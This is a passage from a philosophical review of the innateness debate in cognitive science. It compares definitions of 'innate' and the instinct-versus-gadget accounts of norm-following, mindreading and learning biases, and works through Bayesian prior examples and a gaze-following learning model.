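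In another version, Knobe and Samuels told people how the descriptions differed and asked them to justify their answers, and people then answered more systematically. Northcott and Piccinini take this as a sign that even non-scientists can filter out mistaken assumptions about inner natures. That is encouraging, but a researcher reading about a single trait does not usually have contrasting descriptions to compare, or anyone asking her to justify her choice of word.

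Knobe and Samuels also found that people were less likely to call a behaviour innate if it was morally bad than if it was good. This could be a particular problem in research on social cognition. If people call helpfulness innate more readily than cruelty, some of their disagreement about human nature may come from differences in what they admire.

### Stable traits and protected traits

Many attempts to repair the definition begin with the idea that innate traits are fixed. Stich (1975) considered defining an innate trait as one that appears in the normal course of development. Sober (1998) made this more exact by suggesting that a trait is innate for a given genotype if it emerges in every environment within a range, which amounts to a flat norm of reaction. Human limbs fit this definition well. They need both genes and a womb to develop, but they take much the same form whether the mother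 lives in a desert or a city.

The definition also wrongly counts as innate some traits that everyone picks up from their surroundings. Stich himself saw that it would include the belief that water quenches thirst, and André Ariew has since added the example of the bacteria that live in the human gut. Researchers also have to choose the range of environments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Khalidi objects to including only normal ones because some of the strongest evidence for innateness comes from animals raised in very abnormal conditions, as in the ethologists' deprivation experiments.

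This definition can also be circular. Thalidomide changes how limbs develop, so anyone who wants to call limbs innate has to leave it out of the range of environments. If the only reason for leaving it out is that limbs seem innate, the definition just repeats that assumption.

Ariew raises a further problem with flat norms of reaction. Researchers often plot them by keeping each group of organisms in one constant condition throughout development. An animal might reach the same size at any steady temperature but grow differently when the temperature fluctuates. Ariew therefore prefers to define innateness as canalization, which the biologist C. H. Waddington introduced to explain why embryos reliably produce distinct organs and tissues. Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. The deeper the valley, the harder it is to knock the ball into another. For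 Ariew, a trait is innate to the degree that development produces it despite differences in the starting environment and disturbances along the way.

Ariew's leading example comes from Lorenz, who observed female mallards that had grown up entirely among pintail ducks. They showed no sexual interest in male pintails, but when they first saw a male mallard, they immediately began to court him in the manner of their own species. Growing up among pintails had not changed how their courtship behavior developed. Canalization also comes in degrees and, unlike heritability, concerns the development of an individual animal. Ariew can say that gut bacteria are universal but not innate because he treats universality only as evidence that a trait might be canalized.

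Ariew later used birdsong to show how canalization could put different species on a single scale. Some birds sing their species' song even if they grow up in silence. Others need to hear some song, but any song will do. Still others must hear a tutor of their own species. He considers the first kind of song the most innate and the last kind the least.

Griffiths and Machery (2008) reply that real birds cannot be ranked in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their comparison of two North American species, the brown-headed cowbird and the song sparrow. Hearing other males of its species affects the cowbird's song relatively little and the song sparrow's a great deal, so by that measure the cowbird's song is more innate. But females' reactions during courtship affect the cowbird's song much more than they affect the songs of most sparrows, so by that measure it is less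 innate. A trait has no single degree of canalization, because "the environment" is many different factors.

Some environmental factors that affect a trait are hard to guess. For example, how much a mother rat licks her male pups affects their sexual performance as adults. Before anyone examined licking, that performance might have looked well protected against the environment. A trait can therefore seem canalized because researchers have not yet tested the experience that matters.

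Mameli and Bateson offer a stricter version of canalization, which requires an evolved mechanism that protects the trait against certain changes. This distinguishes traits that are protected against a change from traits that the change simply doesn't affect. Watching television while pregnant has no known effect on a baby's limbs, but presumably no mechanism evolved to protect limbs from it. The stricter version excludes genetic diseases such as phenylketonuria, which a special diet can prevent. People generally call such diseases innate, but no mechanism evolved to ensure that anyone develops them. The stricter version may also include some learned abilities. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that children learn from their culture how to classify plants and animals, and that evolution has made this learning very reliable.

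Ron Mallon and Jonathan Weinberg try to exclude universal beliefs by adding a condition. They require an innate trait to be invariant in normal environments and to come from a "closed" developmental process, which can lead to only one outcome or a few. Changing the environment either has no effect on such a process or stops it. The belief that water quenches thirst is universal, but the process of learning it could have produced countless other beliefs, so the process is open and the belief is not innate.

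Northcott and Piccinini object that the process behind human eye colour has many outcomes, yet eye colour seems highly innate. Mallon and Weinberg could answer that we should count the outcomes for one genotype at a time, since a child with a given set of genes could not have ended up with just any eye colour. That answer seems right, but it means we can't tell whether a process is closed until we decide what to hold constant. The definition also still depends on an account of which environments are normal.

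### Definitions for psychology alone

Two other proposals apply only to the mind, where "innate" usually has something to do with not being learned. Khalidi counts a cognitive capacity as innate if it tends to appear in response to information that is poor compared with the capacity itself. Such a capacity is triggered by the environment rather than learned from it.

Khalidi's definition fits some of the best-known arguments in the field. The linguist Noam Chomsky claims that children know rules of grammar that they could not have worked out from the sentences they hear. Lorenz argued that an isolated stickleback could not have learned from water and food that its rivals have red bellies, though Mameli and Bateson note that the stickleback experiment has not been replicated. The definition also avoids counting the belief about water as innate, because a thirsty child who drinks gets all the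 information she needs to learn it.

To apply the definition, we have to compare amounts of information. Khalidi accepts that they are hard to quantify but thinks we can often see that the input is poor. Gottlieb's ducklings are a difficult case, because the calls they hear in the egg do not teach them what their mother sounds like, but do more than keep them healthy. Lehrman thought that experiences fall along a continuum from those that supply information to those that only support development.

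It is also unclear how much of a child's past counts as input. A three-year-old who defends the rules of daxing has seen only a few minutes of the game. If those minutes are the only input, she seems to bring a great deal to the task herself. But if the input includes three years of praise and correction, the gap between what she has received and what she can do is much smaller. Supporters of the instinct and gadget readings could both accept Khalidi's definition and still disagree about this.

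Samuels proposes instead that a trait is innate if psychology cannot explain, even in principle, how an individual acquired it. Chemistry or neuroscience may be able to, but no account in terms of learning, perception or inference can. This would make sense of how psychologists often use the word. When they call an ability innate, they treat it as a starting point and leave its origins to another science. The definition also excludes learned traits without requiring agreement on what learning is.

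Brain injuries are a problem for this definition. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, is said to have developed new personality traits after an iron rod passed through his head. Psychology cannot explain how the injury produced those traits, but they were not innate. Samuels therefore adds that the trait must result from normal development, which again raises the question of what counts as normal.

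The boundary of psychology causes more trouble. Some songbirds need to hear song before they can sing properly, but it need not be their own species' song. The philosopher Jerry Fodor holds that this kind of triggering is not a psychological process, while many biologists who study behaviour think it is. Mameli and Bateson argue that nothing important depends on who is right. These birds need a different experience from birds that have to learn from a tutor, and we can say so without deciding where psychology ends.

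One of Knobe and Samuels's own experiments also counts against this account as a description of how people use the word. They told some participants that birds learned their song, and others that the birds acquired it through particular interactions between their nerve cells and the environment. If "innate" means "not explainable by psychology", the second description should have made the song seem more innate, but it made no difference to either scientists or other people.

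### Naming the comparison

Northcott and Piccinini return to the distinction between causes inside and outside the organism. They count as innate everything within the organism's boundary at the moment it originates, which for humans is conception. This includes more than genes, because a fertilised egg also contains cytoplasm, mitochondria and chemical marks that affect how genes work. Any later trait is innate to the degree that these intrinsic factors, rather than the environment, cause it.

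They measure the contribution of a cause by asking what would have happened without it. If T is the trait, I stands for the person's intrinsic factors and E for the person's environment, the contribution of the intrinsic factors is

T(I, E) − T(I*, E)

where I* is a different set of intrinsic factors, chosen for comparison. Suppose a man is 2 metres tall and would have been 1.8 metres tall with his friend's intrinsic factors and the same diet. His own factors then contribute 0.2 metres, compared with his friend's. If he would have been 1.9 metres tall on a diet with less protein, his actual diet contributes 0.1 metres, compared with that one. The two contributions do not add up to his height, and Northcott and Piccinini do not expect them to. They have not tried to divide up the 2 metres, so they avoid the problem that Sober raised about "height particles".

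This definition handles several cases that the others cannot. Down syndrome is innate because an extra chromosome produces it across almost any ordinary range of environments, while calluses are acquired because friction produces them in people with almost any genes. A trait caused by a new mutation can be innate even though it is neither an adaptation nor typical of the species. The definition also resolves the puzzle of the cowbird. The bird's intrinsic factors make the difference between singing like a cowbird and singing like another species, while the local females make the difference between one regional dialect and another.

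The drawback is that almost any trait can be innate under some comparison. If a human child and a chimpanzee went to the same school, their intrinsic factors would make an enormous difference to whether they learned to read, while moving the child to another good school would make little difference. Literacy is highly innate relative to those two comparisons, but it is acquired relative to having no school at all.

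Northcott and Piccinini accept that verdicts change in this way, and say the context usually makes clear which comparison someone has in mind. That may be true in medicine, but in the dispute over social cognition the comparison is often unclear, because a researcher could be comparing the toddler with herself, with other children or with a chimpanzee.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth O'Neill proposes that scientists should always state the environments in which a trait does or does not remain the same. A biologist could then correctly say that cowbird song is innate with respect to the songs of other males but not with respect to how females respond, instead of calling it innate without qualification.

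Northcott and Piccinini think this leaves something out. When we call eye colour innate, we often mean that the environment has little effect on it and also that two people's eyes differ because of what each began life with. They also want innateness to be a matter of degree, and see no need to spell out the comparison when it is obvious. The encyclopedia's more basic objection is that once a scientist has stated which environmental changes affect a trait and which do not, it is hard to see what calling it innate adds. Bateson's advice in 1991 was "Say what you mean (even if it uses a bit more space)".

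### Drop the word, or leave it alone?

Griffiths, Machery and Linquist take that advice further and recommend that scientists stop using the word. Mameli and Bateson would also give it up unless someone shows that the i-properties cluster. All of them would like "innate" to have the same standing as "in the blood", a phrase that people still use but that no scientist would try to investigate. Their practical argument is that redefining the word doesn't work, because a researcher who defines it carefully at the start of a paper may slip back into the everyday meaning by the end.

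The philosopher Fiona Cowie thinks it would be better to leave the concept of innateness alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that a vague concept can still lead to good research, as this one did in the work on language that Chomsky inspired. The encyclopedia replies that the research might have gone faster without the word, and that a large output doesn't show that a field is healthy. Between 1900 and 1920, authors in the United States and England published more than 600 articles and books on instinct, and few researchers cite them now except as history. Neither example is decisive, because nobody can observe how linguistics or early psychology would have developed with a different vocabulary.

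Northcott and Piccinini defend "innate" as a useful umbrella term, like "money", which covers coins, bank transfers and, in some places, shells. "Fatal" is similarly useful to doctors, even though there are many ways to die. They searched the medical database PubMed in May 2017 and found almost 98,000 results for "innateness", most from the previous ten years. They also point to immunology, where the "innate" part of the immune system responds to infections in a general way and the "acquired" part changes after particular infections.

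Immunology may well account for many of those search results. The word causes no confusion there because immunologists have given it one technical meaning and don't infer anything further from the everyday one. People who study social cognition haven't agreed on a single meaning. When one of them calls norm-following innate, readers can't tell whether she means that it is universal, that it evolved or that it would be hard to change. The case for dropping the word is therefore much stronger in social cognition than in immunology.

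Some of the proposed definitions remain useful without the word "innate." O'Neill's definition becomes an ordinary prediction, for example that three-year-olds will defend the rules of a new game whether or not their parents have often corrected them. Canalization, in Mameli and Bateson's strict sense, adds the claim that some evolved mechanism makes up for the missing correction, which would need separate evidence. Northcott and Piccinini's formula is a reminder to state which starting points we are comparing, such as two children or a child and a chimpanzee. Khalidi's definition draws attention to how far the child goes beyond what the adult has shown her.

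The remaining two definitions add less. Mallon and Weinberg's requires closed processes only to exclude traits such as the belief about water. Considering a wider range of environments also excludes these traits, since a child who had never encountered water would not have the belief. Samuels's definition still requires a way to decide what counts as psychological, and naming the environments does not help with that.

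## What do instinct and gadget theorists disagree about?

Heyes accepts much of what developmental systems theorists say. In her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*, she writes that there are no pure cases of nature or nurture. But she thinks psychologists should try to separate what each contributes to a mental mechanism. If they don't, she argues, they will either describe every cause, like someone drawing a map at a scale of one mile to the mile, or favour some causes arbitrarily.

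### What explains the fit

People read, imitate and follow norms reasonably well, so the mechanisms they use must somehow suit these tasks. Heyes asks where that fit comes from. It could come from genetically inherited information ("nature"), from information that individuals gather by dealing with the world ("nurture"), or from information they inherit through social interaction ("culture"). This is different from asking how much of one plant's height comes from its genes and how much from its environment, which nobody can answer.

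Lorenz took a similar approach in *Evolution and Modification of Behavior*, his 1965 reply to Lehrman and other critics. If a behaviour suits an animal's surroundings in detail, he argued, information about those surroundings must have reached the animal, either through natural selection among its ancestors or through its own experience. On this view, a deprivation experiment need only remove whatever could have taught the animal the detail in question, such as the colour of a stickleback's rivals. Gottlieb's ducklings show how this argument can go wrong, because an experimenter may overlook a source of information such as the animal's own voice.

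Shea has developed the idea further. A genetic variant may spread because it helps to produce a trait that suits a population's environment. Later generations then inherit DNA carrying information about that environment, which they use as they develop. In this sense, a trait depends on inherited information when past selection, rather than the individual's own experience, explains why it fits its environment. Heyes draws on Shea's account and adds that information can also be inherited socially.

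Calluses are a simple example. Someone who takes up rowing gets them on her hands, and someone who walks barefoot gets them on his feet. Their own experience explains why the thick skin is where they need it. Past selection explains why skin has a useful response to rubbing, growing thicker instead of wearing away. Every callus needs both genes and friction, but its position and the thickening response have different explanations. Ostriches hatch with calluses in the places where they will later rest on the ground, so in their case selection explains the position as well. If the rower wears gloves because her coach told her to, what other people learned explains why her hands have protection that suits the sport.

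Knowing that a trait depends on inherited information tells us only about its history. The trait might still be rare, appear late or be easy to change. The idea of inherited information also doesn't apply to traits that aren't adapted to anything, such as genetic diseases.

### Poverty and wealth of the stimulus

Heyes extends Chomsky's argument about grammar to find out where a fit comes from. Researchers compare what a child can do with what her surroundings could have taught her by that age. If the surroundings offered too little usable information, which Chomsky called "poverty of the stimulus", genetic inheritance presumably supplied the rest. If they offered enough, which Heyes calls "wealth", the child may have learned the ability.

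If the ability varies with wealth, that could be evidence for either nurture or culture. Heyes credits nurture if the ability varies with the child's present surroundings and the child could learn it alone or through kinds of social learning that many animals share. She credits culture if the ability varies with longer-term features of the environment that the child may never meet directly, or if acquiring it requires distinctively human social learning. She writes that what one person learns from another "depends not just on what you do but also on what you know".

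Training experiments can help, but most of the evidence comes from comparing people's abilities with their opportunities to learn. Researchers can make these comparisons between ages, between individuals or groups in one society, between societies, and between species.

One of Heyes's examples comes from Nicaragua, where Pyers and Senghas (2009) studied two groups of deaf people. The first group learned Nicaraguan Sign Language when it had very few signs for mental states, and the second learned it later, when it had more. The first group was ten years older, so its members had more time to watch other people and reflect on their own minds. Yet they were less likely to pass a false-belief test, which checks whether someone can tell that another person is mistaken. Heyes concludes that people learn to read minds largely through conversation.

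The result is good evidence that experience of this kind matters, although nobody assigned people to the two groups, which may have differed in other ways. It is weaker evidence about where the whole ability comes from, because a specialised mechanism for mindreading might need words for mental states before it could develop fully, much as the ducklings needed to hear certain calls.

Heyes also cites a study of five-year-old twins in which identical pairs were no more alike in mindreading than non-identical pairs. This suggests that genetic differences explain little of why some children are better at it than others. The study can't test for anything that all the children inherited.

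How much information is "enough" also depends on the learner. A child who already tends to treat demonstrations as rules will need fewer of them than a child who also considers every other possibility. Researchers therefore have to say what kind of learner they assume before they can call a child's environment rich or poor. Even then, evidence of a rich environment shows only that such a learner could have acquired the ability, not that children actually do so, and it therefore removes only one argument for an instinct. Clear evidence of a poor environment, by contrast, would seriously damage a gadget theory.

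### What reading proves

Heyes needs at least one clear case in which culture has built a specialised mechanism, and she uses reading. Skilled readers have brain processes dedicated to print, but writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, which is too recent for genetic evolution to have produced them. Heyes therefore credits cultural evolution, which works through the demonstrations, instructions and corrections that children get from people who can already read. In her terms, culture changes the mind's "mills" (how people think) as well as its "grist" (what they think about).

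The example of reading weakens some familiar arguments for instincts. Some brain areas specialise in mindreading, and autism, a heritable condition, affects it. Researchers have taken both facts as signs that mindreading is innate. But skilled readers also have brain areas specialised for reading, and dyslexia is heritable too. If these facts do not show that reading is an instinct, the similar facts about mindreading cannot be enough to show that mindreading is one.

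Reading is still only one example, and genetic evolution may have contributed to it indirectly. The anthropologist Dan Sperber points to work by Dehaene and Cohen, who argue that reading reuses a brain area that originally served to identify the outlines of objects. Past selection for seeing objects would then partly explain why people can read so well, and perhaps why scripts look as they do.

The philosophers Roige and Carruthers (2019), in *Cognitive instincts versus cognitive gadgets*, raise another objection to the comparison. Children find reading hard, they argue, but learn to imitate, talk and read minds early, easily and without explicit instruction. Heyes (2019), in *Testing cognitive gadgets*, shares this intuition but thinks it is mistaken. Children enjoy the conversations and games in which they learn to read minds, so adults may not notice how hard the children are working.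 Schools also measure reading carefully, whereas we tend to assume that everyone becomes an expert at understanding other people. In one test, typical adults watched a film of four people spending an evening together and answered questions about what the characters thought and felt. Their scores ranged from 40 to 93 per cent.

That range shows that not all adults are expert mindreaders. It doesn't show that children have to work hard to acquire the basic ability, because people can also differ widely in abilities they acquire easily. Even if children did learn mindreading easily, that wouldn't show it is an instinct, because general-purpose learning can also be easy when children get plenty of practice and frequent rewards.

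### Is there a middle position?

Roige and Carruthers also have a more basic objection. They say Heyes contrasts gadgets with innately specified instincts, but that most nativists have for some years believed only in partly specified learning systems, which children elaborate by learning in a particular domain. For example, a toddler might begin with a tendency to look for rules in what adults do, but need years of experience to become competent with them. On this view, evidence that children learn does not count against nativism, because the inherited system's function is to help them learn.

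Heyes replies to Roige and Carruthers partly by challenging their evidence, including a study of newborn monkeys that measured only one gesture and so could not reliably detect imitation. She grants that an account like theirs could, in principle, accommodate all the data in her book, but she is more impressed by theories that make new predictions than by those that fit known results. It is reasonable to ask Roige and Carruthers for new predictions, but this demand is not evidence against partly specified systems, and it applies equally to gadget theorists who explain known results after the fact.

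More helpfully, Heyes tells other critics in the same reply that she would change her account if there were evidence that humans "genetically inherit specific predispositions for the development of domain-specific cognitive mechanisms". A partly specified learning system would be such a predisposition. So Roige and Carruthers are right that refuting finished instincts is not enough, but Heyes does disagree with them. She thinks genetic evolution made humans friendlier, more attentive to faces and voices, and better at general-purpose learning and self-control, without giving them any predisposition to develop particular mechanisms for mindreading or norms.

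In *Instincts or gadgets?* (2019), Sperber rejects the choice, arguing that both evolved dispositions and culture shape most human cognitive skills. Sometimes a cultural skill helps to fulfil a biological function. Cuisines differ between societies, for example, but all of them have to meet human nutritional needs and appeal to evolved tastes. Other skills use an evolved mechanism without serving its original purpose. Portrait painters and make-up artists, for instance, rely on mechanisms that evolved for recognising faces. Sperber therefore places skills on a continuum. At one end, genes strongly stabilise a skill's development, while at the other, its development depends much more on the environment.

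Heyes seems to accept part of this. In *Cognition blindness and cognitive gadgets* (2019), her response to Sperber and other commentators, she says that researchers need evidence from cognitive science to place human mechanisms "on the continuum between gadgets and instincts". She has also explained that she drew the contrast boldly in her book to show how her view differed from older evolutionary psychology. But if gadgets and instincts are the ends of a continuum, evidence that a skill is not at one end leaves open the possibility that it lies somewhere in between.

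A single continuum is also a problem because a trait can resist one kind of environmental change and be sensitive to another, as Griffiths and Machery showed by comparing songbirds. Skill at cooking, for example, might depend heavily on what a child's family eats and hardly at all on whether anyone gives her lessons. Placing it at one point between instinct and gadget would hide that difference. Sperber's examples are more useful than his continuum, because in each one he names an evolved disposition and explains what people have done with it.

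Heyes often shows that experience changes an ability and concludes that it is a gadget, not an instinct. Turner and Walmsley object to this inference. They cite laboratory experiments on evolution in which selection made animals better prepared for a certain kind of learning but did not replace learning with a fixed response. An ability could therefore be a genetic adaptation to a particular task and still depend on learning. They call this view "moderate nativism".

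Heyes agrees that research on preparedness is the right place to look, but she interprets it differently. She argues, for example, that people readily become afraid of snakes because snakes attract their attention, and that they then learn about snakes by the same computations they use to learn about flowers. She compares the genetic changes to adjustments to a computer's scanner or printer, which leave its central processor unchanged. In her view, gadgets are among the central processes.

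If Heyes is right about the computations, her reply answers the claim that people have a separate kind of learning for snakes. But it doesn't justify concluding that an ability is not a genetic adaptation just because experience changes it. A genetic change that makes snakes more noticeable can make people learn to fear snakes more quickly than they learn to fear flowers, whichever part of the mind it affects. Both sides could accept this description and still disagree about whether to call the result a specialised mechanism.

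### Two accounts of norm-following

Norm-following is a good test of these positions because both sides agree that children learn the content of norms from other people but disagree about the cognitive mechanisms children use to learn and apply them.

Sripada and Stich divide this machinery into two innate parts. An acquisition mechanism works out what the local norms require, and an execution mechanism stores them and motivates people to comply and to punish anyone who does not. Conscious judgement and reasoning form a partly separate system. Besides the universality and early development of norms, Sripada and Stich cite their importance and the fact that people follow and enforce them even when they expect no reward.

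Heyes objects that none of this evidence amounts to an argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Reading is important in many societies but is not innate. Children may follow norms early because adults reveal their attitudes in casual remarks and emotional reactions, even when not trying to teach. People can come to enjoy compliance for its own sake if it has often brought them smiles and attention.

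In her own account, norm psychology is whatever produces three kinds of behaviour: complying with norms, enforcing them, and commenting on what people ought to do. She argues that general-purpose learning is enough for young children to comply with norms and enforce them. The gadget is the explicit reasoning about rules that develops later, once children begin to represent what other people expect.

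Heyes's main evidence against a dedicated acquisition mechanism is that people confuse what is common with what is right. In one study, researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group usually listened to one kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and some said it was not allowed. In another study, adults learned about an imaginary hunting tool called a "stagnar". Their idea of a normal stagnar depended both on the lengths they had seen most often and on which lengths were good for hunting. She argues that a mechanism dedicated to learning what people ought to do should not mix in information about what is common.

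A nativist could reply that what most people do is often a good clue to what they require of others. Heyes would regard this as an evasion unless the nativist also specified the ancestral conditions in which using the clue was useful, and showed that people still make the mistake under similar conditions. Her evidence counts against a mechanism that responds only to approval and disapproval, but much less against one that uses common behaviour as a clue to a norm.

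The evidence that culture builds explicit reasoning about norms has weaknesses too. Heyes reports that children who use words such as "must" and "should" more often tend to have parents who do the same, and that people with more schooling do better on tests of moral reasoning. But parents and children usually share genes as well as conversations, and people who stay longer in education may differ from others before they start. She also cites a study of 10- to 15-year-olds, whose moral reasoning developed more when their parents and friends asked for their opinions and checked that they had understood them. This is better evidence of which experiences help, but a child with an innate norm mechanism might also learn to reason better through good conversations.

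Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) agree with many of Heyes's criticisms of nativism but think she credits young children with too little. They suggest that norm-following grows out of "shared intentionality", a human ability to form joint aims and think in terms of what "we" are doing. This ability would be richer than general-purpose learning but not specific to norms. They report that two- and three-year-olds consider whether players have agreed on a rule, whether someone belongs to the group, and whether an act expresses a norm or only a preference. Many of these studies controlled for how familiar the actions were, so the children were not just objecting to anything new.

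In her reply, *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, Heyes (2022) praises this research but says it rarely tests shared intentionality against a named alternative. Researchers predict that children will protest in one condition but not in another, find this pattern, and count it in favour of their theory, even if a rival theory predicts the same result.

Heyes is right that such results do not establish shared intentionality. But a result can count against a theory even if nobody designed the experiment to test it. If children protest selectively when the actions are equally familiar, they are not protesting only because they dislike the unfamiliar. Heyes can still say that children have learned which objections adults approve of. That would explain the results only if children had already experienced suitable approval for each distinction they draw, which researchers could check.

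The debate has more than two sides. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, Westra and Andrews list theories that appeal to reinforcement learning, to reducing prediction errors, to shared intentionality and to adaptations specific to norms. They propose a pluralist approach instead of searching for one mechanism behind all norm-following. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Kelly, Westra and Setman, 2025), a more recent overview, describes a human tendency to identify, adopt and enforce local norms from an early age. Heyes, Sripada and Stich could all accept that description, because it doesn't specify what produces the tendency.

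### Four separate claims

"Instinct or gadget?" combines at least four claims. The table shows where the two main accounts of norm-following stand on each.

| Claim | Sripada and Stich | Heyes |
|---|---|---|
| The learner has a bias specific to social content | Yes, including mechanisms specific to norms | Yes for faces, voices and social rewards; for norms, only after years of social learning |
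| Genetic selection shaped that bias | Yes | Yes for faces, voices and social rewards, but not for norms |
| The ability develops across a stated range of environments | Yes, in every known society | Yes in every known society, but explicit reasoning needs conversation and other social learning |
| Cultural selection explains why the ability is useful | Not for the basic machinery | Yes, for most people's explicit reasoning about norms |

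Whether a learner has a social bias depends partly on how broadly we define "social" and on whether by "bias" we mean a difference in brain areas or in computations. In response to Vogel and Lockwood, Heyes agrees that people may use partly different brain areas for social and non-social learning while learning in the same way in both.

A bias can be specific to norms even if genetic selection did not shape it. A six-year-old who has spent years hearing about fairness may quickly see a new game in terms of rules, although she had no such tendency as a baby. Genetic selection may also have favoured a bias for reasons other than learning norms. An attraction to voices, for example, helps children learn norms, but also almost everything else that people talk about.

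An ability may develop in a wide range of environments without any special bias, just as the belief that water quenches thirst does. So instinct and gadget theorists can agree that norm-following develops in every known society. They are more likely to disagree about environments that few children experience, such as a home where adults follow norms but rarely talk about them.

The claim about cultural selection needs evidence of its own. The fact that children learn to think about norms from other people shows social inheritance, but not that better ways of thinking have spread because they worked. Heyes considers three explanations for why a mechanism typical of the species might suit its task: genetic selection, deliberate human design and cultural selection. She thinks the evidence is against genetic selection as the main source, and she knows of nobody who set out to build a capacity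 for imitation or mindreading, so she credits the remaining option, cultural selection.

This argument leaves out the possibility, which Heyes herself raises about universal norms, that societies arrive at similar solutions separately. It also presents the three sources as competing explanations, although in Sperber's examples genetic and cultural influences work together. For more direct evidence, researchers would have to show that groups differ in how their members think about norms, that children acquire these differences from the people around them, and that the ways of thinking that work better spread to more people. Heyes has written that measuring how reliably people inherit mental mechanisms in this way would take a radically new kind of research.

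## What does the dispute become when stated as claims about learning biases?

A learning bias is anything in a learner, other than the data it receives, that makes it reach some conclusions more readily than others. Computer scientists call this "inductive bias", and they have studied it closely because no program can generalise without it. The attraction to faces and voices that Heyes attributes to babies is a learning bias, and so are the mechanisms for norms that Sripada and Stich would add.

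### Why every learner has a bias

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, explain the point with dots on a graph. A straight line can pass through all the dots, and so can a curve that swerves between them. Both fit perfectly, so a learner that prefers the line must have some other reason, such as a bias toward simple shapes. More dots would rule out that particular curve, but countless others would still pass through all of them.

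A child who watches an adult dax is in the same position. From what she has seen, it could be that everyone has to push the block with the bat, or that only this adult has to, or only with this board, or only while the puppet is out of the room. If she expects Max to use the bat, something besides the demonstration led her to that conclusion.

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) summarizes the "no free lunch" theorems as showing that a learning method that does well on one type of data must do badly on others. A learner with no bias would have no reason to predict one thing over another in any new case. Even Heyes's general-purpose learner has biases, such as a readiness to connect events that happen close together. Both camps must therefore accept that children have biases, but they can still disagree about how strong a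 bias is, how specific it is to social content, which part of learning it affects and where it came from.

### Two children, one rule

Bayes' rule gives an exact way to describe the strength of a bias. For a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability that the learner assigns to the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses. Two learners can see the same data, agree about what each hypothesis predicts, and still reach different conclusions because their priors differ.

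Suppose two children are estimating how often people disapprove when someone breaks a procedure that an adult has demonstrated. Call this frequency p. A convenient prior for a frequency is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) gives each value of p a weight proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and its mean is a/(a + b). If a child then sees n violations, and d of them draw disapproval, the probability of that data is proportional to pᵈ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ. Multiplying the two expressions gives a new Beta distribution, with mean

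(a + d) / (a + b + n)

One child starts from a Beta(1,1) prior, under which every frequency of disapproval, from never to always, is equally likely. The other starts from Beta(8,2) and expects disapproval in 80 per cent of cases. The table gives their estimates in four separate situations.

| What the child has seen | Starting from Beta(1,1) | Starting from Beta(8,2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.80 |
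| 3 disapprovals in 3 cases | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0 disapprovals in 10 cases | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 0 disapprovals in 100 cases | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The children start with very different expectations, but after three disapprovals their expectations are almost the same. The difference between them will therefore be hard to see if adults reliably correct mistakes. Ten cases without disapproval reveal it, because one child now thinks disapproval is rare and the other still expects it two times in five. After a hundred such cases, both think it is rare, so a built-in bias can matter greatly when there are few data and still be overcome when there are enough.

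This affects how we should interpret the experiment Heyes proposed, in which adults reward children for doing the opposite of what they see. If a few trials don't reverse the children's protests, the children might have a strong bias that more trials would overcome. If many trials reverse the protests, the children may still have begun with a bias.

The strength of a prior is also separate from its mean. A child who started from Beta(80,20) would expect disapproval 80 per cent of the time, but ten cases without disapproval would lower her estimate only to 0.73, and a hundred would lower it to 0.40. If a child gives zero probability to every frequency below one half, no evidence can convince her that disapproval is rare, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence, and a prior of zero makes the product zero.

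These numbers do not indicate whether an expectation is innate or learned. If the child with the Beta(1,1) prior sees eight violations and seven draw disapproval, she ends up with Beta(8,2). From then on, she will learn exactly as the other child does, even if the other child was born with that expectation.

### Attention, reward, hypothesis and learning rate

A bias can act at several points in learning. An attention bias affects which data the child takes in. Suppose ten violations all draw a frown, but a child who rarely looks at faces notices only five of the frowns and assumes that nobody minded the other violations. Starting from a Beta(1,1) prior, she will estimate the probability that a violation draws a frown at 0.50, whereas a child who watched every face will estimate it at 0.92.

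A reward bias affects what the child wants. Two children may both expect disapproval four times out of five for breaking a procedure, but only the one who minds disapproval will stick to the procedure. She will then see less of what happens when she breaks it, so the bias can also change the data she gets.

A hypothesis bias makes some conclusions more probable than others before any data arrive, as the Beta(8,2) prior does. It can also affect what kind of conclusion a child considers, such as a rule for everyone or one adult's habit. A learning-rate bias affects how much each observation changes her estimate. If a child who starts from Beta(1,1) counts every disapproval twice, three in a row raise her estimate to 0.88 instead of 0.80.

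These biases can produce the same behavior. A child who protests after one demonstration may have watched the adult closely, cared a lot about approval, expected a rule from the start or learned unusually fast from a single correction. Researchers can in principle separate these possibilities. Eye-tracking can show whether two children looked at the same frowns. A hypothesis bias should affect what children expect before they have any evidence, whereas a learning-rate bias should appear only as they get evidence.

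In these terms, Heyes accepts that people inherit social biases in attention and reward, but not that they inherit a hypothesis bias about norms. The acquisition mechanism that Sripada and Stich propose would largely be a hypothesis bias.

### A model that learns to follow gaze

Gaze-following means looking where someone else is looking, and most infants can do it by 9 to 12 months. Some psychologists have attributed it to an innate module, or to an inborn sensitivity to other people's intentions. Triesch, Teuscher and colleagues (2006), in *Gaze following*, built a computer model of gaze-following that includes neither.

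Their simulated infant prefers to look at faces and interesting objects. It also habituates, meaning that anything it looks at becomes less rewarding for a while. Its caregiver tends to look at things the infant will find interesting. The infant looks at the caregiver's face, loses interest and looks away. If it happens to look in the same direction as the caregiver, it is likely to find something rewarding. Over many repetitions, it learns which way to look when the caregiver's head is at a given angle.

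The infant does this by temporal difference learning, which compares the reward it expected with the reward it got. In the basic form, the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the reward the infant expected from its situation, r is the reward it received, V(s′) is what it expects from its new situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. When δ is positive, things have gone better than expected, and the infant becomes more likely to do the same again.

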